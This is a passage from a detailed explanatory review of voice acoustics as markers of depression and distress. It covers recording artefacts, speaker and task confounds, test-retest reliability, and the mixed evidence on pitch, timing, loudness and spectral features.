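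Researchers can partly work out what an embedding represents. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) trains small networks, called probes, to predict F0, stress and speech sounds from each layer. In *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?*, Nguyen, Fredouille and colleagues (2026) studied a wav2vec 2.0 model that rated the intelligibility of people with mouth and throat cancer. They compared its layers with the measurements underlying eGeMAPS. In every layer, the strongest correlation was with the first MFCC, which mostly measures spectral tilt. Such a correlation shows only that the embedding contains the information, and a depression classifier built on the embedding may not use it.

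Depression detection also may not need the extra flexibility. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) reports that a simple model with a well-chosen subset of acoustic features outperformed more complex alternatives on the extended DAIC-WOZ interviews.

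## Recording conditions, speakers and tasks that change the measurements

Shimmer can more than double without any change in the speaker. Özel (2025), in *Acoustic Changes in Voicemail Transmission Induced by Mobile Phones*, recorded 45 healthy men holding an "ah" in a soundproof room, with a studio microphone and an iPhone side by side, and sent the iPhone recording as a WhatsApp voice message. Average shimmer was 2.6% in the microphone recording and 6.2% in the voice message. The usual upper limit for a healthy voice is 3%. Jitter rose from 0.35% to 0.47%, while F0 changed by only 0.3 hertz.

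The phone and studio recordings differed in both microphone and WhatsApp compression, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Özel also acknowledges that the studio microphone was a stage model with an uneven response. But both the phone and the app affect the voice messages that a screening tool would analyse, so their combined effect is the relevant figure for the tool's buyer.

### Microphones, rooms and phone processing

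No microphone responds equally to all frequencies. Awan, Bensoussan and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts*, played 24 recorded voices, from healthy to severely hoarse, through the mouth of a dummy head and torso. The dummy plays each sentence the same way every time, so differences between recordings come from the equipment or the room. The two phones they tested boosted sound near 2,500 hertz by 2 to 3 decibels and also sound above 7,000 hertz. The iPad responded fairly evenly up to 10,000 hertz.

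The balance of energy below and above 4,000 hertz depended very strongly on the device and hardly at all on room noise. Values from phones and tablets still correlated at 0.95 or better, on average, with those from a laboratory microphone. The devices ranked the voices in nearly the same order but produced different values. High correlation is therefore not enough for a tool with a fixed threshold. If one phone model reads 2 decibels low for everybody, its values will correlate perfectly with the laboratory microphone's, but the threshold will be wrong for all of that phone's users.

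Autocorrelation estimates of F0 were robust, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 for the two test sentences. A second method, which estimates pitch from the cepstrum (the spectrum of the log spectrum), had a correlation of only 0.25 for the sentence with an ordinary mix of consonants. In one noisy room, with an iPad 45 centimetres away, this method estimated the pitch of 15 of the 24 voices at close to 450 hertz, the highest value its settings allowed.

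Distance from the microphone matters mostly because of noise. Speech loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while the noise in the room stays the same, so moving a tablet from 30 to 45 centimetres away narrows the gap between voice and noise by about 3.5 decibels. Awan and colleagues used noise from three ordinary examination rooms, which were 11 to 15 decibels louder than their sound booth.

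Gain is the amplification a device applies before storing the sound. A fixed gain multiplies every sample by the same number, so it changes loudness but not jitter, shimmer or HNR. Doubling the amplitude quadruples the energy and raises openSMILE's loudness by 59%. Many phones also adjust the gain automatically, turning quiet speech up and loud speech down, so a voice that trails off can appear steady in the recording.

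Room acoustics and software also affect the measured length of pauses. Echo carries each sound into the silence after it, which can shorten the measured pause. Noise suppression can lengthen it if the software also removes breaths and the quiet ends of words.

A traditional telephone line carries frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. A pitch of 100 hertz lies below that band, but autocorrelation can still find it because the harmonics at 300, 400 and 500 hertz together repeat every 10 milliseconds. The line affects measures of spectral shape more. The alpha ratio and the Hammarberg index both use energy up to 5,000 hertz, and the line removes much of it.

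Compression affects some features far more than others. *Sexual Identity, Gender-Nonconformity, and Acoustic Speech Characteristics* cites a comparison in which compression shifted the first two formants by only 3 to 9 hertz, which is trivial because vowels differ by hundreds of hertz. Özel's results suggest that compression distorts the small amplitude differences measured by shimmer much more easily.

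Large collections often mix all of these conditions. *Applications of speech analysis in diseases' assessment, prediction and diagnosis* (2026) describes a crowdsourced set of health recordings in which half the files have 16,000 samples per second, 37% have 44,100 and 2.6% have 8,000. A file with 8,000 samples per second contains no sound above 4,000 hertz, and converting it to a higher rate does not restore the missing sound.

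### Why a microphone shifts the average MFCCs

The energy a microphone records at frequency f in frame t is the energy of the speech multiplied by the microphone's response:

X(f, t) = S(f, t) × H(f)

The speech S changes from frame to frame, but the response H does not. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log X(f, t) = log S(f, t) + log H(f)

The same is approximately true of the mel bands, provided the response is fairly level within each one. The cosine transform that produces MFCCs is a weighted sum, so it carries the added term straight through:

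c_rec(n, t) = c(n, t) + k(n), where k(n) = Σ h(b) cos[πn(b − ½) / B]

Here h(b) is the log response in band b. Because k(n) is the same in every frame, it shifts the average of each coefficient by k(n) and does not change the standard deviation.

In the earlier example, four bands had log energies of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and c(1) was 6.3. A microphone that boosts the upper two bands by 3 decibels doubles their energy, which adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to each of their log energies. This lowers c(1) to 5.4, as a brighter voice would.

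The standard remedy is cepstral mean subtraction, which subtracts each recording's own average c̄_rec(n) from every frame:

c_rec(n, t) − c̄_rec(n) = [c(n, t) + k(n)] − [c̄(n) + k(n)] = c(n, t) − c̄(n)

Cepstral mean subtraction removes the microphone term k(n), but it also removes c̄(n), the speaker's own average, which reflects vocal tract length, habitual breathiness and any dullness that depression might add to the whole recording. Everyone's average MFCCs become zero. Menne and colleagues found a higher average first MFCC in depressed patients than in healthy volunteers. The subtraction would erase this difference whether it came from the illness or from the recording tablet.

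Calibration removes only the microphone term. An engineer plays the same test noise to the device and to a microphone with a flat response, and the difference between the two log spectra gives this term, h(b). This is practical for a clinic with ten identical tablets, but much less practical for an app that runs on thousands of phone models.

Comparing a person with their own earlier recordings on the same phone also works, because subtracting one average from the other cancels k(n). This gives monitoring an advantage over screening strangers, as long as the phone's position and settings stay the same.

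None of these corrections fully removes noise. Noise adds to the energy before the logarithm is taken, giving log(S × H + N), where S is the speech, H is the effect of the recording channel and N is the noise. It dominates quiet frames and barely affects loud ones, so no single constant can remove it. A constant also can't fully correct for automatic gain and noise suppression, which vary with the sound, or for echo, which usually lasts longer than one 25-millisecond frame.

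### The speaker's body, language and health

Voice features carry much more information about who is speaking than about how the person feels. In *Collecting Prosody in the Wild* (Koch, Bemmann and colleagues, 2026), 560 German adults read short sentences into their own phones and rated their mood at the time. A classifier using eGeMAPS features identified the speaker's sex with 92% balanced accuracy. Predictions of how pleasant people felt correlated with their answers at only 0.02, and predictions of how activated they felt at 0.12. Reading set sentences may suppress emotion, and the study measured passing mood rather than depression.

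Stable differences between participants accounted for about a third of the variance in pitch range and more than two thirds of the variance in loudness and harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR). Because participants used their own phones, these differences include differences between phones. Loudness and HNR are also the two features most affected by the phone, which may explain part of their larger share.

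Pitch affects vocal-fold measures. *Study on Acoustic Perturbation Characteristics of Mandarin Vowels across the lifespan* reports that absolute jitter and shimmer fell as pitch rose, with correlations stronger than −0.85 in almost every age and sex group. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because absolute jitter is measured in units of time and lower voices have longer cycles. Someone who speaks at a lower pitch when depressed could therefore show more jitter and shimmer without any loss of muscle control.

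Language and dialect change the features too. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so its speakers need to vary their pitch in ways that English speakers don't. Speakers of different dialects pronounce vowels differently, which changes their average formant frequencies.

Illness is harder to deal with because it can change the same features in the same direction as depression is thought to. A cold swells the vocal folds and blocks the nose, altering both source and filter. Years of smoking thicken the vocal folds and lower pitch. *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026) lists HNR, jitter, shimmer and MFCCs as common features for detecting respiratory disease. Parkinson's disease often makes speech quiet and monotonous, much like the speech Kraepelin described in depression.

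Even subtle brain changes might affect pauses in speech. Van den Berg, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, recorded 50 older people with normal cognition. Those with deposits of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, paused slightly more in two of three tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

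The effects of illness can also be difficult to separate from those of the recording setup. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) reports a difference between patients with chronic lung disease and healthy people that remained after matching for age, but could not rule out the phone, the room or the gain as the cause.

A person's voice also varies with tiredness, hydration, recent talking and the menstrual cycle. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments in which dehydration affected vocal-fold irregularity and noise. *Collection and Analysis of Repeated Speech Samples* (Cummins, White and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 45 women who recorded themselves three times a day for a week. Their voices changed significantly over the day but not over the week, and voice quality was worst in the morning. A clinic that records patients before work and healthy volunteers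 in the afternoon could therefore mistake time-of-day differences for signs of illness.

Medication is a particular problem because people with depression are much more likely to take antidepressants, many of which dry the mouth. Menne and colleagues found no significant difference in any feature between medicated and unmedicated patients, but this is weak evidence that medication has no effect. Only five or six of the patients at one of their two clinics were on antidepressants, too few to detect anything but a large effect, and doctors may have prescribed the drugs to the more severely ill. Both clinics also excluded people taking sedatives, so the comparison did not test the effects of sedation, which could plausibly slow speech.

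### The speaking task

Tasks that ask speakers to hold a vowel isolate the function of the larynx. When speakers read the same text aloud, differences between their recordings can't come from vocabulary. Spontaneous speech is closest to a telehealth call and requires planning, which may reveal slow thinking, but its content varies between speakers. Emotional storytelling is meant to bring out the speaker's mood, but the recording also reflects the emotion of the story.

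Awan and colleagues state that jitter, shimmer and HNR are not valid measures in sentences, and Özel's procedure shows why. He discarded the first and last 20 cycles of every held vowel to avoid the irregular vibration at its start and end. At 127 hertz, those 40 cycles last about a third of a second. A vowel in conversation often lasts only a tenth of a second, or 13 cycles, so his procedure would discard all of it. Neighbouring consonants also add variation.

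Healthy volunteers at one of Menne and colleagues' clinics averaged 12.7% shimmer while telling a story, more than four times the limit for a held vowel. Different software may explain part of the gap, but applying the held-vowel limit to these recordings would classify nearly every healthy voice as disordered.

Cepstral peak prominence is a better measure of voice quality for running speech. It measures how far the peak produced by regular vibration rises above the rest of the cepstrum, and it doesn't require the software to locate individual cycles. In Awan and colleagues' tests, its values correlated on average at 0.97 or better with those from the laboratory microphone, although noise lowered the values.

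The measurements also depend on which part of the recording the software analyses. Cummins and colleagues had 28 healthy people read a passage. On the first day, pitch had a typical standard deviation of 2.8 semitones over the whole reading and 0.4 semitones within its "ah" vowels. The first formant was 482 hertz over the whole reading and 639 hertz in those vowels.

In open-ended tasks, people speak for different lengths of time, which can affect measures such as total pause time. When Menne and colleagues asked for a negative story, healthy people's recordings averaged 31 seconds and depressed patients' 81. The patients' pauses added up to 47 seconds, compared with 17 for the healthy group. Most of that difference came from the patients' longer stories, since pauses made up about 58% of their recordings and 56% of the healthy group's.

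The listener can also differ between groups. In *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, the patients' training recordings were messages to their doctors or the doctors' secretaries, while healthy volunteers chose messages from their daily routine. People probably speak differently to a doctor than to a friend, whatever their mood.

### Stability over days and weeks

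Researchers usually express test-retest reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of a feature's variation that comes from lasting differences between people. An ICC of 1 means repeated recordings give each person the same value, and 0 means they don't distinguish people at all. By a common rule, 0.75 is good.

Van den Berg and colleagues had participants record themselves at home over five days and repeat the procedure two to three weeks later. Only F0, of the 11 features, reached a reliability of 0.75 from a single recording. Jitter had to be averaged over two or three recordings, depending on the task, and some pause measures over five.

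If the fluctuations are independent, averaging m recordings raises a single-recording ICC of r to

r_m = m r / [1 + (m − 1) r]

A feature with an ICC of 0.5 in a single recording reaches 0.75 with three recordings. A feature that needs five recordings to reach 0.75 has a single-recording ICC of about 0.38.

Other studies found no better reliability. Cummins and colleagues summarise a study that recorded 40 young adults twice within three days, in which only half of 56 features had at least moderate reliability. Another study they summarise, of 46 people recorded months apart, had a similar result. Participants in these studies read the same texts each time, so practice may account for some of the change between recordings.

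Recording length also affects how consistent the measurements are. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) found that mean F0 and mean energy became consistent within 10 to 20 words, whereas pitch range and word duration were still not consistent after 200. Even consistent features may not track depression severity. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, all four features were highly consistent within each interview, but none correlated with PHQ-8 scores by more than 0.044.

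Low reliability is especially damaging to monitoring. If a feature has an ICC of 0.75, its ordinary fluctuation is √(1 − 0.75), or 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference between two recordings fluctuates by √2 × 0.5, or 0.71. About 95% of differences will fall within 1.4 standard deviations even if nobody's health changes. At Menne and colleagues' Aachen clinic, depressed and healthy speakers differed in shimmer by about 0.8 standard deviations. At that reliability, a patient's shimmer could fall by that much on recovery and the change would still look like ordinary fluctuation.

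### The size of these effects beside depression

Menne and colleagues recorded the same storytelling task in Aachen and Oldenburg, so the difference between depressed and healthy people can be compared with the difference between healthy people at the two sites. The last column gives Özel's results for held vowels.

| Feature | Healthy to depressed, Aachen | Healthy in Aachen to healthy in Oldenburg | Studio microphone to WhatsApp |
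|---|---|---|---|
| Shimmer (%) | 12.7 to 14.7 | 12.7 to 16.9 | 2.6 to 6.2 |
| Jitter, five-cycle version (%) | 1.16 to 1.40 | 1.16 to 1.75 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| First MFCC | 85 to 102 | 85 to 105 | not measured |

For shimmer and jitter, the difference between sites is more than twice the difference attributed to depression, and in Oldenburg the depressed patients had lower shimmer than the healthy volunteers. Equipment, distance to the mouth and age could all have contributed. Aachen used an iPad and Oldenburg a Samsung tablet, neither clinic fixed the distance to the mouth, and the healthy volunteers in Oldenburg were on average 16 years older. A tool that compares a new patient's shimmer with a stored norm would be exposed to all of these differences.

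Published results come from similarly mixed conditions. Briganti and Lechien's *Speech and Voice Quality as Digital Biomarkers in Depression* includes eight studies in clinical settings and four on smartphones. *AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring* (2025), a review of 96 studies of various diseases, identifies the recording device, language and speaking task as significant reasons their results differ.

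### A recording protocol

Cummins and colleagues published a laboratory protocol and explained each choice. The steps below adapt it for a clinic that wants to test or use a voice tool.

1. Use one device model for everyone, including the healthy comparison group, and log the model and software version. If people must use their own phones, keep each person on the same phone so that the microphone term cancels between sessions.
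2. Fix the distance. A headset stays in place when the speaker moves and picks up less of the room. A desk microphone is less intrusive, and Cummins and colleagues placed theirs 30 centimetres away because the manufacturer specifies its frequency response at that distance.
3. Set the gain once, low enough that loud speech does not distort, and turn off automatic gain and noise suppression. Some video-call software doesn't allow this, which is a good reason to record separately from the call.
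4. Choose a quiet room with soft furnishings to reduce echo. Record a few seconds of silence to document the noise level and to check later whether a classifier can "detect" depression from the room alone.
5. Save uncompressed audio with at least 16,000 samples per second. Koch and colleagues extracted the features on the phone and deleted the sound immediately. This protected privacy but left them unable to check whether people had read the right sentences, so a validation study should keep the audio, with consent.
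6. Record each person at the same time of day. Cummins and colleagues kept repeat sessions within 30 minutes of the original time.
7. Ask about sleep, colds, smoking, recent voice use, food and drink, and all medication, including the time of the last dose. Offer water first.
8. Use a held "ah" for jitter and shimmer, a factual text for prosody and a picture description for pauses. Cummins and colleagues preferred factual texts because participants in an earlier depression study had put on a storytelling voice when they read a story. Change the text and picture each time to limit practice effects. Van den Berg and colleagues also needed fewer recordings for good reliability when the picture changed.
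9. Average recordings from several days. Van den Berg and colleagues settled on four, which 90% of their participants completed.
10. Write the rules for rejecting recordings in advance, and report how many people in each group they remove. Koch and colleagues discarded 12% of their recordings, most of them because HNR was zero or below. That rule removes noisy rooms, but it may also remove people with very hoarse voices.

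## How the voice differs in depression and distress

As a group, depressed people speak more slowly, pause for longer and talk more quietly than healthy people. The evidence for other changes, such as lower pitch and higher jitter, is much less consistent. Most of these changes also occur in other illnesses.

*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, 56 of which examined depression. The table shows which way each voice feature usually changes in depression and how many studies measured it.

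| Feature | Usual direction in depression | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Lower average or less variation | 47 |
| Speech rate | Slower | 19 |
| Pauses | Longer or more frequent | 27 |
| Loudness | Quieter | 38 |
| Jitter | Variable, often higher | 24 |
| Shimmer | Variable, often higher | 23 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Variable, often lower | 23 |
| Formants | Variable | 28 |
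| MFCCs | No consistent direction | 37 |

These counts show how often each feature was studied, not how many studies support a particular finding. Uy and colleagues do not report how many of the 47 pitch studies found a lower pitch. The studies also defined depression differently, some by psychiatric diagnosis and others by questionnaire, so two studies that found the same change in the voice may not have measured the same condition.

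An older and larger review, *A systematic review on automated clinical depression diagnosis* (Mao, Wu and Chen, 2023), has a similar problem. It included 264 studies, 140 of which used the voice, but its table of key acoustic findings covers only ten. It also excluded papers from before 2022 that had fewer citations than years since publication. Researchers probably cite striking results more often than null ones, so this rule may have made the literature look more consistent than it is.

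### Pitch

Most reviews describe depressed voices as lower in pitch. Briganti and Lechien report a lower average pitch across the studies they reviewed. *Beyond words* (Wan Ahmad, Tukiran and Mat Zain, 2025) found, across 18 studies in eight languages, that pitch fell as severity rose.

The difference in pitch almost disappeared when Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, pooled measurements from the only six of their 17 studies that gave usable figures. Depressed people's pitch was 1.82 hertz lower on average, about a fifth of a semitone for a voice at 150 hertz. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 8 hertz lower to 4 hertz higher.

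The six studies are a poor basis for a firm conclusion either way. According to the review's tables, one compared people with rheumatoid arthritis to healthy volunteers, and two had no control group. Depression may still lower pitch in some people, but the confident statements in other reviews are based on very little numerical evidence.

The link between depression and pitch may also differ between men and women. Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues tabulate the results of *Association between acoustic speech features and non-severe levels of anxiety and depression*, a study of 112 Portuguese adults. Women with depressive symptoms had a lower average pitch than women without them (182 hertz against 192), but men with symptoms had a higher average pitch than men without them (152 hertz against 125). The review *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults* reports the reverse, with higher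 pitch in depressed women and lower pitch in depressed men.

Pitch usually varies less in depression, but these measurements also conflict. Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues list a standard deviation of 27.2 hertz for the depressed patients in Alpert and colleagues' study and 31.4 hertz for the healthy group. For the women Seifpanahi and colleagues recorded, they list a higher figure in the depressed group, 9.3 hertz compared with 6.8 in the healthy group.

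The speaking task may explain some of the conflict. In a study by Horwitz and colleagues, summarised by Ettore and colleagues, 35 patients both read aloud and talked freely. As depression became more severe, pitch measures fell in the read speech and rose in the free speech. If that pattern holds more widely, a tool trained on read speech could treat higher pitch in a telehealth conversation as a sign of milder depression when it indicates more severe depression.

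### Timing and loudness

Slower speech and longer pauses are the best-supported changes. *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* (Lee, Kang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 132 studies of speech, sleep, movement and other digital measures. It found slower speech consistently linked to more severe depression, and longer pauses in most studies. But the studies reported speech results too inconsistently to pool, so there is no reliable estimate of the average difference.

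*Using speech recognition technology to investigate the association between timing-related speech features*, one of the larger studies, recorded ten minutes of free speech from 97 people with major depression, 68 with bipolar disorder and 76 healthy people. People with more severe depression spoke more slowly, paused more and took longer to answer. A tool that records a reply to a single written prompt can't measure how long someone takes to answer, because there is no spoken question to time the answer from.

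Even timing has contrary evidence, such as the near-zero correlation that Yeh and colleagues found between word duration and PHQ-8 scores.

Depressed people usually speak more quietly. In a study by Wang and colleagues, described by Ettore and colleagues, 47 depressed and 57 healthy people watched videos, answered questions, read aloud and described pictures. The depressed group was quieter in every task, whether the material was positive, neutral or negative, and the difference was large. Five of the 12 studies in Briganti and Lechien's review measured loudness, but few of them gave figures.

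Mao and colleagues report that "acoustic volume" falls as depression worsens, but they mistakenly group this with evidence of lower voices. Nicholas Cummins's team, which did the original work, used the term for the size of the region that a speaker's MFCCs occupy, not for loudness. A small volume means that the speech sounds are more alike, and a loud speaker can have one.

Depressed people also say less, which can stop a tool from working at all. In a German hospital study discussed below, one patient recorded 23 videos without speaking in any. The researchers had to exclude this patient because silence has no pitch or formants to analyse.

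### Vocal-fold stability

People with depression often have less stable voices, with higher jitter and shimmer and a lower harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR). Menne and colleagues found that jitter and shimmer each correlated moderately with BDI-II scores when people told a positive story, and the result held at both of their clinics.

Other studies found the opposite. In Seifpanahi and colleagues' study, depressed women had slightly lower shimmer than healthy women (3.7% against 4.2%) and a higher HNR (21.2 decibels against 19.7), so by these measures their voices were more stable. Jitter was almost the same in both groups (0.46 against 0.44). Ettore and colleagues list a study of 219 people by Hönig and colleagues in which shimmer fell as depression became more severe. Lee and colleagues conclude that the evidence on both jitter and shimmer is mixed.

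Pitch could account for some of this disagreement, because jitter and shimmer tend to rise as pitch falls and depression doesn't change pitch consistently.

### Articulation and spectral shape

If depression makes speech less precise, vowels should move closer together. *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* (Lombardo, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that measured the vowel space of 253 people in conversation. Vowel space averaged 0.49 in those whose questionnaire indicated depression and 0.55 in the others, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. If the values follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62.

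Findings on individual formants are less consistent. Mao and colleagues cite a study that found lower first and second formants in depression. The review of older adults reports lower values in depressed women and higher values in depressed men, which could cancel out in a mixed-sex sample.

Findings on spectral shape differ on how the voice changes in depression. Mao and colleagues list a finding of tenser voices, while Ettore and colleagues list one of breathier voices, which usually have weaker high frequencies than tense ones. The review of older adults reports both a lower spectral slope and a lower alpha ratio. Under the standard definitions, a lower slope indicates a duller voice and a lower alpha ratio indicates a brighter one, so these two results conflict unless the studies used different frequency bands or reversed the ratio.

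MFCCs often separate depressed from healthy speakers within one dataset, but the direction of the difference can change between datasets. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Vocal Acoustic Features as Potential Biomarkers for Identifying/Diagnosing Depression*, recorded 71 patients at a Beijing hospital and 62 healthy people from the surrounding community. Everyone read a positive, a neutral and a negative text, each about 200 Chinese characters long. All 12 MFCCs were higher in the patients, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the fifth and seventh were lower in depressed people.

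The differences Zhao and colleagues reported are suspiciously large. For the second MFCC, the groups differed by about 1.7 standard deviations, four times the difference in vowel space above. All 15 features in the study differed between the groups, and the patients' values for the first MFCC were more than three times as spread out as the healthy group's. The reported average F0 was between 14 and 44 hertz, which is too low to be anyone's speaking pitch. The groups may have differed in recording conditions, such as background noise, as well as in mood.

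Comparing patients with one another avoids the problem of a mismatched healthy group. Within the patient group, the fourth and seventh MFCCs correlated moderately with PHQ-9 scores (0.36 to 0.46), whichever text the patients read. In the study's regression, the seventh MFCC explained about a fifth of the variation in scores. But neither MFCC correlated notably with the anxiety and bodily-symptom items of the Hamilton Depression Scale, which a clinician fills in. The emotion of the text also made no difference to the gap between patients and healthy people, so this study gives little support to the idea that emotional material brings out depression in the voice.

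### Changes within the same person

A difference in voice between depressed and healthy people doesn't show that a person's voice changes when they become depressed. People who have always spoken slowly may be more common in the depressed group.

Treatment studies avoid this problem by following the same people over time. In a 2007 study by Mundt and colleagues, summarised in *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* (Wadle, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues, 2024), 35 patients made weekly recordings through an automated telephone system for six weeks. Those who improved ended with higher and more varied pitch, faster speech and shorter pauses, while the others showed none of these changes.

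The same team's larger study, *Vocal acoustic biomarkers of depression severity and treatment response* (Mundt, Vogel and colleagues, 2012), followed 105 patients through a four-week trial that compared an antidepressant with a placebo. By the end, patients who responded to treatment paused less, spoke faster and had a higher pitch. Non-responders also spoke faster, but the increase was smaller. Practice probably explains some of the change in both groups, since people usually get quicker at a task they repeat. A monitoring tool that ignored practice would report improvement in patients who were still just as ill.

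The literature on treatment is also smaller than it looks, because three later papers reanalysed the recordings of the original 35 patients. Their results do not all match those of the first paper. According to Wadle and colleagues, Quatieri and Malyska (2012), in *Vocal-source biomarkers for depression*, found lower pitch variability in less depressed patients, the reverse of the 2007 result, and attributed this to their use of conversation instead of reading. Ettore and colleagues list the 2012 result in the opposite direction, so anyone relying on it should check the original paper.

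An interviewer's voice can also change as a patient recovers. Wadle and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues that recorded clinical interviews at seven-week intervals. As patients recovered, both they and their interviewers left shorter gaps before speaking, but only the interviewers' pitch variability changed. A tool that doesn't separate the two speakers properly could therefore measure the interviewer's reaction to the patient's progress.

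#### Twenty-two patients over three weeks

Wadle and colleagues' own study took many more measurements of each person. They gave phones to 30 inpatients in Mannheim, Germany, who were having sleep deprivation therapy, which involves staying awake for about 36 hours. This often lifts patients' mood quickly, but the effect usually fades after they sleep. Two or three times a day for up to 26 days, the patients rated their symptoms and recorded a short video about how they felt. The researchers analysed 716 recordings from 22 patients, an average of 32 each.

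Patients spoke more slowly and paused longer when they felt more depressed, but the link was very weak. A recording whose pauses were a tenth of a second longer than the patient's average went with a depression score only 0.05 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3, although a tenth of a second is a considerable change when the average pause is 0.26 seconds. Pause length, speech rate and pitch variability together explained about 2% of the variation in depression scores.

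Loudness had the strongest link to depression scores. A recording one standard deviation louder went with a score 0.30 standard deviations lower. This is promising, but it came from an exploratory analysis of many features. The patients also held the phones themselves, and someone who feels worse may hold a phone lower or further away.

Wadle and colleagues found that pitch variability rose when patients felt more depressed, contrary to the usual expectation. This may be partly because they used the eGeMAPS measure of variability, which depends on average pitch. If a patient's average pitch drops from 150 to 140 hertz while the melody stays the same, the measure rises by 4%. It could be inflated further if the software misread the pitch of tired, creaky voices by an octave, which is a particular concern here because the study kept people awake for 36 hours.

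*Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression* (Hartnagel, Emden and colleagues, 2024) tested whether machine learning could do better with the same patients and 89 features. The models did no better than chance on patients they had not been trained on. They also did no better than chance when trained on the earlier half of the recordings and tested on the later half, the test closest to real monitoring.

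The models succeeded only when the researchers mixed training and test recordings in time, by assigning alternate recordings to each set. The best model then explained 34% of the variation in depression scores. However, lasting differences between patients accounted for 47% of the total variation, so a model could have reached 34% by recognising each patient's voice and predicting roughly that patient's average score, without detecting any change in mood.

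#### Longer studies

Larger and longer studies are starting to appear. Hartnagel and colleagues describe a European project, RADAR-CNS, in which 461 people with depression recorded themselves every two weeks for 18 months. Depression severity was linked to speech rate, articulation rate and loudness, and Uy and colleagues note that the links with speech rate and loudness held across languages and countries. These group results don't show how reliably an individual patient's voice changes with their symptoms.

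Studies disagree on whether louder speech is a good sign. In *Digital Voice Journaling for Depressive Symptoms in Youth*, young people with louder voices were less likely to recover, while those with higher second and third formants were more likely to.

Long studies also lose many participants. In *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, 92 outpatients in Seoul gave a first interview, and 43 attended the one a year later. The share with moderate to severe depression fell from 62% to 23%. Some patients had recovered, but others may have stopped coming because they were too ill. Comparing the average voice at the start and end would mix recovery with dropout, so researchers have to compare each person with their own earlier recordings.

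Patients' voices tend to change as their depression improves, most clearly in speed and pauses. But no study here shows that a tool can reliably detect whether a particular patient is improving. The changes that Wadle and colleagues measured are far smaller than the normal variation between two recordings of the same healthy person.

### Acute stress, anxiety and post-traumatic stress

Some evidence supports the common expectation that stress raises the pitch of the voice and depression lowers and flattens it, but only two of the 68 studies in Uy and colleagues' review examined stress. In one, Sigmund found that male students spoke at a higher average pitch during exam stress and that the spectra of their vowels changed. In the other, König and colleagues recorded 89 French healthcare workers by telephone during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that the features linked to stress depended on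 the speaking task and the speaker's sex.

One study examined exam stress, which is acute, while König and colleagues used the Perceived Stress Scale, a questionnaire about how stressful people have found their lives over the past month. A person can score highly on this scale and still be calm during the recording.

High pitch isn't specific to stress either. *Fast and accurate assessment of depression based on voice acoustic features* cites research in which positive emotions made voices higher, louder and faster. A tool that measures only these features may therefore fail to distinguish excitement from panic.

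If stress and depression do move pitch in opposite directions, a single distress score based on pitch could be misleading. Suppose stress raises a person's pitch by one semitone and depression lowers it by one. A score that increases with pitch would flag the stressed person and rate the depressed person as unusually well. Someone who was both stressed and depressed might have an ordinary pitch and an ordinary score. A patient whose pitch rose as their depression lifted would appear to be getting more stressed.

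Reporting separate scores for stress and depression, each tested against its own reference label, is better than scoring any departure from average pitch, whether higher or lower. A single score of that kind would flag healthy people with naturally high or low voices, unless the tool had earlier recordings of each person for comparison. It would also miss people in whom the effects of stress and depression on pitch cancel out.

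Anxiety often accompanies depression, and it may push the same voice feature in the opposite direction, which a single score would hide. Zhao and colleagues' depressed patients averaged 21 on the Hamilton Anxiety Scale, and the researchers describe their anxiety symptoms as obvious. These patients had a lower zero-crossing rate than healthy people. The rate counts how often the sound wave passes through zero, and it tends to be higher when a voice has more high-frequency energy. Among the patients, though, it was higher in those with more anxiety, with a correlation of 0.31 when they read the positive text. This is one result among many tests and may be a coincidence.

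Research on anxiety alone, for which Uy and colleagues found nine studies, is less consistent than research on depression. In a large online sample, Teferra and colleagues found that anxiety was weakly linked to speaking time, shimmer and negative language. Ciampelli and colleagues found that adolescents' voices helped predict later social anxiety disorder, though the predictive features differed between boys and girls.

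In the few studies so far, people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) sound more like people with depression than people under acute stress, even though people with PTSD are often tense and easily startled. Uy and colleagues describe a study of male veterans by Marmar and colleagues, in which the features that identified PTSD included slower articulation, less variation in tone and flatter energy. In the vowel-space study that Lombardo and colleagues describe, people who screened positive for PTSD averaged 0.51 on the vowel-space measure, compared with 0.56 for the others. The difference of 0.34 standard deviations is close to the 0.43 for depression.

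Some of this similarity must come from people who have both conditions. Ettore and colleagues cite an estimate that 52% of people with PTSD also have major depression. To find out what PTSD adds, researchers would need to compare people with both conditions to people with only one, using much larger samples than most of these studies have.

### Whether any change is specific to depression

No single voice feature is known to be specific to depression. The clearest overlap is with schizophrenia. Lombardo and colleagues describe a comparison of 45 people with schizophrenia and 35 healthy people, in which the patients spoke more slowly, paused more, varied their pitch less and had quieter voices. Depressed speech is typically described the same way.

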